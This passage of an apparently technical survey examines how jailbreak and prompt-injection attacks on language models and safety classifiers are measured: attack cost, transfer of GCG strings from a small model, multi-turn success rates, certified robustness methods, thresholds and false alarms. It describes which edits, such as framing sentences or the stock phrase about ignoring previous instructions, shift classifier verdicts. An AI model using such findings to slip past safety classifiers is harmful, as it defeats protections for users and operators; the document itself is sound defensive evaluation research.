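The larger Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much computation to attack with GCG as the smallest one, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects against compute-intensive attacks but does little against less intensive ones. The success rates support this, but the computation ratios exaggerate it. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes far more computation even if the attack needs no more steps. The total for each step also includes the computation used by a separate 8-billion-parameter judge that checks whether the attack worked. The judge uses the same amount whatever the target, and for the smallest model it accounts for nearly all the computation in a template step.

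Additional training didn't always make models more robust. Tulu 3 was most robust after an early stage in which it learned from example answers, and later stages made all three attacks more successful. Safety training on Qwen3 4B slightly increased the computing effort needed for the template attack but nearly doubled the success rate of GCG. Against the rewriting attack, the ordinary version of Qwen3 4B was more robust at low levels of effort and the safety-trained version at higher levels, so a comparison at a single level could favour either. For the safety-trained model, the effort needed to reach 50% risk with templates varied about fivefold between types of harm.

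An attacker may not need to run a computationally intensive search on the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and then used them against Qwen3 8B. The success rate rose quickly and levelled off at 15%, after which further computation on the small model barely increased it.

The absolute TFLOP values need some caution. The paper gives the judge's input as roughly 2,000 tokens, which by its formula requires 32 TFLOPs per step, yet it reports a total of only 8.2 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk on the smallest model. The figures would be consistent if the stated lengths were in characters, at about four per token. Such an error should affect comparisons between models under the same attack less than the values themselves.

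### Cost per successful attack

A simpler summary is the average effort an attacker needs for each success. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per goal by the ASR, then divides the result by the same figure for an undefended model. Suppose an attacker makes an average of 20 attempts per goal and succeeds on 10% of goals. Each success then takes an average of 200 attempts. If the attacker makes an average of 2 attempts per goal against the undefended model and succeeds on 80% of goals, each success takes 2.5 attempts, so the defence increases the attempts needed per success by a factor of 80.

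The average number of attempts per success can depend on when the attacker gives up on a seed. If every attempt on every seed has a probability p = 0.01 of success, the average is 100 under any limit. But if 1% of seeds always succeed and the rest never do, the average is 100 with a limit of one attempt per seed and 9,901 with a limit of 100. The classifier is the same under both limits, and the extra attempts all go to seeds that never succeed. A report of attempts per success therefore needs to state the attempt limit.

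For small classifiers, generating the edited inputs will often take more computation than classifying them. By the 2NL formula, the larger Prompt Guard 2 needs about 0.09 TFLOPs to check 512 tokens, while a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 7 TFLOPs to write a new version of that length. Counting only the classifier's computation here would leave out nearly all of the total. *Risk Under Pressure* measures whether language models gave harmful answers, not whether a classifier changed its verdict, so it can't supply the missing figures for classifiers.

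### Single messages and whole conversations

An attempt can be a single message or an entire conversation, and the choice can change how the tested systems rank. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports results for 15 closed language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Both authors work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 separate attack prompts and ran a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models, in which the attacker could respond to earlier answers.

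| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) of the 15 models, although single prompts succeeded against it about 12 times as often as against GPT-5.4. Turning on reasoning lowered Grok's multi-turn ASR to 43.5%.

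Conley and Chang argue that single-turn results poorly predict how well a model resists attacks in a longer conversation. The reversals support this, but they don't isolate the effect of extra turns. An attacker who can hold a conversation can also stop after one message, so with the same prompts and goals, the multi-turn ASR should be at least as high as the single-turn ASR. But for all three Nova models it was 26 to 35 points lower, so the two tests must have differed in the attacks and not only in the number of turns.

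The multi-turn figures are also less precise than they would be with 6,986 independent attacks. The attacks came from 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model, and attacks within the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. Differences of a few points between models may be due to chance, but the gap between Nova 2 Lite and GPT-5.4 is probably too large to be.

Conley and Chang tested language models without separate content filters, so their ranking can't be applied to classifiers. A language model receives the whole conversation when it answers, but a classifier may receive only the latest message. A request spread over five messages then reaches the classifier as five separate texts, each of which may look harmless. If the application passes it the full conversation instead, every new turn adds text to the input. Reports of multi-turn classifier tests should state which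 input the classifier received.

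## Guaranteed minimum number of edits

If an attack flips a classifier's verdict with eight edits, fewer edits might also be enough. Ruling that out requires a proof that the verdict stays the same for every text within seven edits of the seed. Such a proof is called a robustness certificate, and the number of edits it covers is the certified radius.

### Upper and lower bounds

Let m be the smallest number of edits that flips the verdict on a seed prompt. If an attack succeeds with a edits and a certificate has radius r, then

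r + 1 ≤ m ≤ a.

If the certified radius is 3 and an attack succeeds with 8 edits, m is at least 4 and at most 8. A better attack can lower the upper bound and a better proof can raise the lower one, but the exact value of m is unknown until they meet. The two bounds must count edits in the same unit and allow the same operations. For example, a certificate for word substitutions does not cover attacks that insert words.

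Neither a failed attack nor a failed proof changes either bound, since the search may have been weak or the proof method too crude. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe certificates as sound but not complete. A certified verdict can't change within the radius, but a verdict without a certificate may still be hard to flip.

Testing every possible edited text is infeasible. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) estimate in *RS-Del* that checking all edits of up to 128 bytes to a program file would take more than 10³⁰⁸ classifier calls. The two main methods avoid this by running an ordinary classifier on many shortened versions of the text and combining the results by a fixed rule. The certificate applies only to this combined classifier, not to the ordinary one on its own.

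### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a defense against attackers who add tokens to a harmful prompt.

1. The operator chooses d, the largest number of added tokens to cover, and where those tokens may be.
2. The classifier labels the text as received.
3. The procedure deletes up to d tokens in every permitted way, and the classifier labels each remainder.
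4. The procedure flags the text if the classifier flagged the full text or any remainder.

Suppose the classifier flags a seed prompt and an attacker then adds at most d tokens in the permitted places. One of the deletions removes exactly those tokens and leaves the seed prompt, so the procedure flags the edited text too.

For example, suppose the seed is the four tokens A B C D and the attacker appends x y. With d = 3 and deletions only from the end, the classifier checks ABCDxy, ABCDx, ABCD (the seed) and ABC.

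The proof holds whatever tokens are added, so a tester can measure the guarantee without running attacks. The procedure is guaranteed to flag a share of harmful prompts at least equal to the classifier's recall on the unedited prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured a recall of 92% on 520 harmful requests for Llama 2, a general language model that they prompted to act as a classifier. A small DistilBERT classifier that they trained flagged all 120 of its test requests (95% confidence interval 97% to 100%).

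An automated search found 12-token endings that got every harmful test prompt past the unprotected DistilBERT classifier, so m is at most 12 for those prompts. With erase-and-check and d = 20, an ending must have at least 21 tokens to flip the verdict on a prompt that DistilBERT flags.

The number of checks depends mainly on where the attacker may add tokens:

| Permitted additions | Number of checks for a text of n tokens | Examples with n = 30 |
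|---|---|---|
| An ending of up to d tokens | 1 + d | 21 for d = 20 |
| One block of up to d tokens anywhere | 1 + d(2n − d + 1)/2 | 411 for d = 20 |
| Up to d tokens scattered anywhere | 1 + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) | 466 for d = 2; 768,212 for d = 6 |

For scattered tokens, DistilBERT took an average of 0.32 seconds per prompt with d = 2 and 28.11 seconds with d = 6. Those prompts averaged about 14 tokens. A text of 512 tokens, the most that Prompt Guard 2 reads at once, would need 131,329 checks for two scattered tokens.

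False alarms also increase with d, because one flagged remainder is enough to flag a harmless text. For example, deleting the first word of "Never share your password with strangers" leaves an instruction that a classifier might reasonably flag. If each remainder had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would flag about 2% of harmless texts and 466 checks about 37%. The real increase should be slower because the remainders overlap and tend to be classified the same way.

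Kumar and colleagues reduced the problem by training DistilBERT on remainders of safe prompts, labelled as safe. With blocks of up to 30 tokens, it still passed 98.3% of safe prompts. That is 2 false alarms in 120, so the true false-alarm rate could be between 0.2% and 5.9%. The safe prompts were general-knowledge questions written by ChatGPT, which are probably easier to tell from attacks than much of what real users write. Llama 2 had no such training, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at blocks of 12 tokens because its accuracy and speed had fallen too far.

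For attacks that add an ending, checking a random 30% of the remainders still caught more than 90% of them in the test. But this loses the guarantee, because the one remainder that would reveal the attack may be skipped.

The guarantee also covers only additions. If the attacker replaces a word of the seed prompt, no deletion can bring the original word back.

### Randomised deletion

RS-Del covers insertions, deletions and substitutions together. It deletes elements at random instead of trying every deletion, and takes a vote:

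1. Make many copies of the text. In each copy, delete every element (a byte, word or token) independently with probability p.
2. Classify every copy. With two labels and equal thresholds, the label with more votes becomes the verdict.
3. Calculate μ, a lower confidence bound on the winning label's true share of the vote.
4. Calculate the certified radius, rounding down:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − μ) / log p⌋.

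If an attacker replaces r elements, a copy loses all of them with probability pʳ and is then identical to a copy of the original text with the same deletions. Only the other copies, a share of 1 − pʳ, can vote differently, so the winning label keeps at least μ − (1 − pʳ) of the vote. The verdict can't change while this is at least one half, and solving for r gives the formula. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions.

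With p = 0.995 and μ = 0.90, the radius is log 0.60 / log 0.995, which rounds down to 101. Even a unanimous vote gives only 138. Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del with MalConv, a neural network that detects malicious Windows programs from their bytes. Without random deletion, MalConv's accuracy was 98.9%.

| Deletion probability | Accuracy on unedited files | Median certified radius, in bytes | Largest radius the formula allows |
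|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The last column gives the upper limits, calculated by setting μ = 1. The medians are at or just below these limits, so the votes were nearly unanimous for at least half of the files. A more confident classifier could hardly have raised the medians. Only a higher deletion rate would raise them, but accuracy fell sharply when the deletion rate reached 99.9%.

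Deleting 99.5% of a file's bytes works because program files are long. The median radius of 137 bytes was about 0.06% of a file, which implies files of roughly 250,000 bytes, so over 1,000 bytes remain after deletion. The same rate would delete every word of a 30-word message 86% of the time.

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) applied the method to words and extended it to more than two labels. Of their tasks, spam detection is the closest to screening prompts. The emails averaged 228 words, and at a 90% deletion rate the median certified radius was 6 words, again the most the formula allows at that rate. Accuracy was 97.81%, compared with 98.02% for the ordinary classifier. For film reviews of similar length, the median radius was only 2 words and accuracy fell from 93.47% to 88.26%, perhaps because a single word such as "not" can decide whether a review is favourable.

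Each certificate took 5,000 classifier calls, 1,000 for the verdict and 4,000 for the radius. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 takes 19.3 milliseconds for a full-length text, so 5,000 calls in a row would take about 97 seconds, although thinned copies are shorter and can run in parallel. The certificates hold only with 95% confidence because the vote is taken on a sample of thinned copies.

A fixed deletion rate suits some text lengths better than others. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete more from long texts than from short ones, which raised the mean certified radius by over 50% on average. They also report that the number of texts covered by the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That increase corresponds to only about five more words of radius, because in the spam test a radius of 6 words covered about 10³⁹ texts, or six to seven orders of magnitude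 per word.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At radius 0 it equals ordinary accuracy if every verdict gets a certificate, and it never rises as r grows. The published figure for erase-and-check covers only harmful prompts, so it is a certified recall.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) provide a third kind of certificate in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. They limit how much one edit can change the scores of a convolutional network, a relatively simple type of classifier. The score margin then gives the certified radius after a single call to the classifier, but the radii are very small.

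| Method and model | Task | Edits covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, DistilBERT | Detecting harmful requests | Up to d added tokens | 100% |
| Erase-and-check, Llama 2 | Detecting harmful requests | Up to d added tokens | 92% |
| RS-Del, MalConv | Detecting malicious programs | 128 bytes, any operation | 91% |
| Score limit, convolutional network | Sorting news by topic | 1 edit, any operation | 38.8% |
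| Score limit, convolutional network | Sorting news by topic | 2 edits, any operation | 13.9% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks, units and permitted edits all differ. Changing d would not change the erase-and-check figures, but it would change the method's false alarms and running time.

The guarantee also depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Kumar and colleagues show that if erase-and-check required most of the texts it checks to be flagged, instead of just one, d = 20 could cover an ending of at most 10 tokens. In RS-Del, lowering the share of votes needed for "malicious" raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy. By the formula, a radius of 582 means classifying a file as malicious when only about 5% of its copies are flagged. The lower threshold also shrinks the radii for benign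 files, but this matters less because few attackers want a harmless file blocked.

### Certificates for jailbreaks and guardrails in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on jailbreaks often gives guarantees about the probability that a defence succeeds rather than the number of edits an attacker needs. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses, came with a certificate that assumed any attack fails once the defence changes k or more of the attack's characters. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this assumption rarely holds, because attack success declines gradually as more characters change. It assumes instead that attacks fail with at least a stated probability. Its guarantee therefore depends on the data used to estimate that probability, which may not represent a new attack. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify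 Smoothing* (2026) also gives a guarantee about the probability that a defence succeeds.

*CluCERT* (2025) does certify a number of edits, but only substituted tokens. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) likewise counts changed units. It keeps k of a text's N units in each copy and gives a condition for a certified radius of r:

winning share − runner-up share > 1 − 2q, where q = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

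Here q is the share of copies that contain none of the changed units. This condition appears too weak. With N = 200, k = 10 and r = 5, q is 0.77 and the required lead is −0.54, so even a vote of 51% to 49% would be certified. But the votes of 23% of the copies could change, which is more than enough to reverse that result. The usual worst-case argument requires a lead of more than 2 − 2q, or 0.46 here.

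*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) analyses guardrail classifiers directly and describes itself as the first formal safety analysis of them. It defines regions that represent kinds of harmful behaviour and checks mathematically whether the classifier's score stays above the threshold throughout each region. Certified coverage was 90% for a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. A more cautious threshold raised BERT's coverage to 100% but probably also increased false alarms. An advantage over edit distance is that a region can include very different wordings of the same request, but the method doesn't give a number of edits.

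Other guarantees hold only on average. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the roughly 2,000 calls of random smoothing with a test that takes less computation, tuned so that the share of inputs it approves even though their verdict flips stays below a chosen limit. On images, the test certified 56% of inputs with one call for the certificate, compared with 70% for the full method. The limit applies to all inputs together, not to attacks alone, so if 1% of messages are attacks and the limit is 5%, every attack could get through without exceeding it.

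Jawad and colleagues' judge instructions also have a guarantee that holds only on average. When they allowed up to 100 attempts per attack, the miss rate stayed at or below 7%, while it reached 80% for instructions optimised by two ordinary methods. These test results are encouraging, but another attacker might do better.

No one seems to have published a certified radius covering all three edit operations for injection classifiers such as Prompt Guard 2 yet. Existing radii of this kind are mostly for classifiers of spam, news, reviews and malware.

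### Attacks outside the radius

A certified radius of 6 words does not cover a translation or full paraphrase, which changes most of the words in a message. Even ordinary word replacement can exceed the certified radius. At the rate given earlier, the synonym attack TextFooler would change about 17 words in a 231-word film review, while the median certified radius for such reviews was only 2 words. That rate comes from attacks on an unprotected classifier.

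Added text can also be too long for erase-and-check. The outside opinions that Hu and colleagues added to JEV's requests had a median length of 195 characters, or about 49 tokens at four characters per token, which is more than the 20 or 30 tokens in the erase-and-check tests. The problem is worse for a prompt injection in a web page. If the seed is only the malicious instruction, the rest of the page is added text, and d would have to be thousands of tokens.

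A larger radius isn't always desirable either, because a few edits can change what a text means. In an example from Huang and colleagues, "He likes cat" is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of 1 for "He likes cat" must give all three sentences the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. Similarly, a classifier that passes the advice about passwords with a certified radius of 1 must also pass the version without "Never". Huang and colleagues therefore call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

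Defenders of certificates can argue that even a limited guarantee is useful, because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Stronger attacks broke the 12 defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested, but no attack can break a valid certificate within its radius. Some real attacks, such as the 20-token endings that automated searches produce, are also small enough to cover.

Certified methods may also help against attacks that make more edits than the certificate covers. In the spam test, TextFooler reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 97.6% to 36.2%, but CERT-ED's only from 97.2% to 95.5%. RS-Del had the lowest attack success rate against four of six malware attacks, although four of the six made far more edits than its certificate covers.

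These results come from ordinary attack tests and share all their weaknesses. Huang and colleagues stopped any attack on CERT-ED that was still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. On one set of news articles, every run of an attack called Clare ran out of time, so CERT-ED's accuracy was 93.2% both before and after the attack. The unchanged accuracy is not evidence that the verdicts would withstand a longer search.

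## Thresholds and false alarms

A classifier that flags every text has a flip rate of zero but a false positive rate (FPR) of 100%, so it is unusable. Lowering the threshold of an ordinary classifier moves the classifier towards this extreme, making its verdicts harder to flip without making it any better at telling attacks from harmless texts.

### The same scores at different thresholds

Suppose a classifier gives the following scores to five malicious seed prompts while a tester makes three successive edits to each:

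| Malicious seed | Unedited | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Ten benign texts score 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.12, 0.15, 0.24, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75. The threshold determines everything else:

| Threshold | Seeds flagged unedited | First-flip indices | Flip rate over flagged seeds | Seeds flagged at every edit | FPR |
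|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 5 | None | 0% | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 5 | None | 0% | 5 of 5 | 60% |
| 0.30 | 5 | 1, 3 | 40% | 3 of 5 | 30% |
| 0.50 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 1, 2 | 67% | 1 of 5 | 10% |

Raising the threshold can make a seed's first flip come earlier, but not later. Seed 2 never flips at 0.30, flips at the third edit at 0.50, and flips at the second edit at 0.70. The flip rate, however, can fall as the threshold rises. It drops from 75% to 67% between 0.50 and 0.70 because the classifier no longer flags the unedited seed 4, which is then left out of the calculation. A tester who looked only at the flip rate would call 0.70 more robust, even though no more attacks stay blocked after editing and one more gets through unedited.

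### Recall under editing at a fixed false-positive rate

A better measure fixes the FPR and counts all the attacks:

1. Choose an acceptable FPR, say 1%, and find the lowest threshold at which the classifier flags no more than that share of a set of benign texts.
2. Score every malicious seed and all its edited versions up to the edit budget.
3. Count the seeds that score above the threshold in every version, including the unedited one, and divide by the number of all malicious seeds.

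The result, recall under editing, equals the ordinary recall multiplied by one minus the flip rate over flagged seeds. At a threshold of 0.50, the example gives 80% × 25% = 20%. A classifier can't score well by flagging everything, because the false positive rate is fixed, or by flagging only the most blatant attacks, because missed attacks stay in the denominator.

To draw the curve over all thresholds, the tester needs only the lowest score that each seed reached (0.88, 0.44, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.12 in the example). The horizontal axis shows the FPR at each threshold, and the vertical axis shows the share of seeds whose lowest score is above that threshold. A second curve, the usual ROC curve, shows the ordinary recall from the unedited scores. The vertical gap between the two curves is the recall lost to editing, which in the example is 40 points at an FPR of 30% and 60 points at an FPR of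 20%.

This shortcut works for edits fixed in advance. A search that uses feedback may stop as soon as a version passes, so its final score depends on the threshold. The tester then has to repeat the search at each threshold, or run it to the full budget, trying to lower the score as far as possible.

The benign texts used to set the threshold should not also be used to report the FPR. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) used the same texts for both in *PromptShield*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, and write that they should have set the threshold on separate ones. Liu (2026) also set thresholds on the test texts in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, and notes that this favours the detectors. When the benign set is small, a few unusual texts can move the threshold a long way. One of Liu's sets has 585 texts, so an FPR of 1% allows five false alarms.

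### Why benign texts need edits too

If a tester edits only the attacks, a classifier that flags text because of the edits will look robust. Li and colleagues found that adding a sentence that called a phishing email a training example raised the share of injections flagged by Prompt Guard 2 from 66% to 100%. That is an improvement only if the same sentence doesn't raise the scores of harmless texts.

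In another test, Li and colleagues edited benign requests by adding a sentence saying that the wording might sound alarming but was legitimate. The share of these requests that the GLM judges flagged rose from 9–12% to 19–31%, while the changes for JEV and the GPT judges were within their normal noise.

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, included such controls in a test of eleven detectors on legal contracts. Besides attacks, they inserted an ordinary clause about notices and a harmless request that automated reviewers mention the contract's effective date. A detector from Horizon Labs flagged 54% of previously unflagged contracts when attacks in contract language were added, but also 38% when a harmless passage was added. Much of its apparent recall on these attacks was therefore a response to the insertion itself rather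 than to the attack. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model used as a judge, flagged the harmless request at least 80% of the time, while the larger Claude Opus 4.8 did not flag it.

Benign and malicious texts should be counted differently. An attacker can pick whichever version passes, so a malicious seed should count as missed if any version gets through. Most ordinary users send one version and have no reason to look for the one that scores highest. The FPR should therefore be an average over the edited benign texts, not the share of benign seeds with at least one flagged version. If the edits raise benign scores, keeping the FPR at 1% requires a higher threshold, which lowers the recall under editing.

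### False alarms from JEV and the language-model judges

In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported that JEV flagged 27% of benign moderation requests, while the five language-model judges flagged 9% to 17%. The benign requests were written as counterparts to the harmful ones, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary messages. JEV flagged none of the benign texts in the injection and phishing tests.

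These false alarms change the picture of JEV's robustness. JEV had the lowest flip rate of the six systems under the sentence that made requests look less serious. Multiplying each system's recall by the share of verdicts that survived gives its recall under this one edit:

| System | FPR | Recall, unedited | Flagged requests that passed after the edit | Recall under the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
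| JEV | 27% | 79% | 9% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15% | 79% | 56% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 81% | 54% | 37% |
| GLM-5.3 | 12% | 88% | 25% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9% | 81% | 28% | 58% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 89% | 15% | 76% |

GLM-5.1 flagged 76% of the edited attacks and JEV flagged 72%, but GLM-5.1 had less than half as many false alarms. With only 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, the difference in recall could easily be chance, and some of the messages that passed may have been harmless enough to allow. Still, JEV's better flip rate didn't give it higher recall on edited attacks. A fair comparison with the GPT judges would require setting all the systems to the same FPR. JEV's thresholds would have to be raised, which would probably lower its 72% recall.

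### Prompt Guard 2 and tied scores

Li and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for the injection test, except with Prompt Guard 2, which gave the injected texts a median score of 0.002 and would have flagged none of them at 0.5. For Prompt Guard 2, Li and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores for clean texts, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. The actual rate was 5% for the 86M version, with a recall of 64%, and 4% for the 22M version, with a recall of 11%.

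They missed the target because many clean texts had the same score. A threshold can't separate equal scores, so the FPR jumps whenever the threshold passes a group of them. Suppose 5 of 100 clean texts share the highest score, 0.003. A threshold just below 0.003 flags all five and one just above it flags none, so the FPR can be 5% or 0% but nothing in between. The clean texts in this case probably scored the same because they were so similar, with harmless filler in place of the attack.

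A tester can sometimes break ties by recording more decimal places or by using more varied benign texts. Choosing at random which tied texts to flag would give an average FPR of 1%, but the classifier would then change its verdict on identical inputs. If the ties remain, the tester should report the recall at the nearest FPRs the classifier can reach. Judges that state their confidence in coarse steps have the same problem, which is why Heimann and colleagues give no recall at 1% FPR for their two Claude judges.

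The 22M version did much better in Liu's test, with 60.8% recall at a 1% FPR, although the attacks came from the same benchmark, InjecAgent. Liu hid them in product names from a shopping tool and included the benchmark's "enhanced" attacks. An experiment by Heimann and colleagues suggests why the choice of attacks matters so much. Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 gave bare instructions an average score below 0.1, and adding the stock phrase about ignoring previous instructions raised the average by 0.90. This fits Meta's definition of an attack as an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. For this classifier, the share of test attacks with such a phrase could matter more than the exact threshold.

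### Evaluation at very low false-positive rates

Even a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% may be too high, because most messages are harmless. Suppose an application receives 100,000 messages, 100 of which are attacks. A classifier with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 3% catches 90 attacks and raises 2,997 false alarms, so 97% of the messages it blocks are harmless. At an FPR of 0.1%, it would raise about 100 false alarms.

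Jacob and colleagues therefore measured recall at FPRs down to 0.05%, on about 24,000 texts. They compared existing detectors with their own, which they trained on a separate part of the benchmark:

| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
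| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | Not reachable |
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard but a lower recall at 1% FPR. Even the detector with an almost perfect AUC missed more than half of the attacks at the lowest FPR. For the DeBERTa version, no usable threshold gave an FPR of 0.05%, so Jacob and colleagues recorded its recall as zero.

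Recall at a 1% false positive rate means little unless it is reported with the benign texts used to measure that rate. For the first Prompt Guard, it was 12.8% here, 21.2% on Meta's later data sheet and 71% in Meta's original evaluation.

Very strict thresholds can also make verdicts easier to flip. The first Prompt Guard needed a threshold of 0.99988 to bring its FPR down to about 1%. At that setting, an edit that lowers a score from 0.9999 to 0.9998 changes the verdict, but at a threshold of 0.50 it would not. A flip rate measured at the default threshold is therefore weak evidence of how easily the same classifier's verdicts flip at a low FPR. Liu and Jacob et al. used attacks that did not adapt to the detector, so their recall figures are best read as upper limits on recall when attackers edit their inputs.

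### Harmless texts with suspicious words

Some classifiers learn to associate single words such as "ignore" with attacks and then flag harmless texts that contain them. Li and Liu (*InjecGuard*, 2024) call this over-defence and built a test set for it, NotInject. They picked out words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary prompts, and had a language model and three security experts remove irrelevant ones. A language model then wrote 339 harmless texts, 113 each with one, two and three of the remaining words.

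| Classifier | Ordinary benign texts passed | NotInject texts passed | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 26.8% | 0.9% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 86.2% | 56.6% | 48.6% |
| InjecGuard | 85.7% | 87.3% | 77.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 95.2% | 99.7% | 28.3% |

The NotInject result is most informative when compared with the result on ordinary texts. ProtectAI v2 passed 30 percentage points fewer NotInject texts than ordinary texts, which suggests that the suspicious words in NotInject caused the additional false alarms. The first Prompt Guard flagged 73% of ordinary texts, so those words explain only part of its failure on NotInject. Llama Guard 3 passed nearly everything, including most of the attacks.

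InjecGuard's good result calls for some caution because Li and Liu made training texts for it in much the same way as they had made NotInject. They had the same language model write harmless texts around words that an earlier version of the detector had wrongly flagged. Liu later tested the detector, renamed PIGuard, on harmless outputs from an agent's tools. It flagged 29.5% of them, including a short confirmation that a password had been updated, which it scored 1.00.

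Newer classifiers do better on NotInject, but some still raise more false alarms on texts with more suspicious words. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the texts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. The rate rose from 0% to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and from 0% to 2.7% for Llama Guard 4, while LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, flagged none of the 339 texts. These groups contain different texts, so the results don't show how adding words to the same text affects false alarms. A tester could measure this by adding the words to benign seeds one at a time.

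### Long texts and input handling

Most small classifiers can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so the application needs a way to handle longer texts. If it truncates them, text that a tester adds past the cut-off has no effect on the verdict. Text added at the start may push the malicious part past the cut-off, and a flipped verdict would then result from the truncation rather than from how the classifier scores the malicious text.

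The alternative is to split the text and combine the scores of the parts. Heimann and colleagues split contracts into segments, of 512 tokens for most detectors, and flagged a contract if any segment scored above 0.5. This rule increases false alarms on long documents. The median contract had 13 segments. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the contract would have a 12% chance, and the longest contract, with 358 segments, would have a 97% chance. Keeping the FPR at 1% for a contract with 13 segments would require an FPR of about 0.08% per segment. The threshold should therefore be set using whole documents, processed as the application will process them.

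In practice, segments of the same contract tend to score alike, and the share of contracts flagged varied widely by detector. In a public collection of 510 contracts, two detectors flagged every contract, while the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.2%. The number of segments also depends on the detector's tokenizer. A separate collection of 683 contracts produced 10,054 segments with one tokenizer and 12,185 with another.

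When a text's score is the highest of its segment scores, adding segments can't lower it, so an attack stays flagged as long as its own segment is unchanged. But each new segment is another chance of a false alarm, so tests should also lengthen benign texts by the same amount. In the September 2026 lengthening study, the first flips came well beyond the 512 tokens that Prompt Guard processes at once, so those flip rates partly reflect how the study handled long inputs.

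Even within one segment, surrounding text can hide an attack from a classifier. Heimann and colleagues scored four blunt attacks alone and then inside contracts. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four alone, but only 2% of the contracts that contained those three. Prompt Guard 2 86M flagged two of the four alone and 90% of the contracts that contained those two. Very short segments can also cause errors. The first Prompt Guard's false alarm rate fell by 37 percentage points when contract excerpts grew from 64 to 96 tokens, so a short final segment could determine how the whole document was classified. Heimann and colleagues avoided this by dividing the remaining text evenly between the last two segments.

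Other ways of combining scores cause different errors. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) averages the two highest scores from overlapping segments, so that one unusual segment has less influence. But if an attack fits in one segment, its score is averaged with the score of harmless text. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would average to 0.5, whereas a text short enough for a single segment would keep its score of 0.9. In a test that lengthens the text, the verdict might change as soon as the text needs a second segment.

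Formatting also affects the scores. In one of Liu's tests, removing the field names from tool outputs lowered PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% at the default threshold. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of a text, and changing that label from "other" to "tool result" lowered the FPR on one benchmark from 85.6% to 4.4%. After any such change, the tester has to set the threshold again before comparing recall. When Liu did this for PIGuard, its recall at 1% FPR was 3.0% without the field names and 2.1% with them, so the new format lowered the scores without making attacks much easier to tell from harmless outputs.

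## Whether a flipped input still works as an attack

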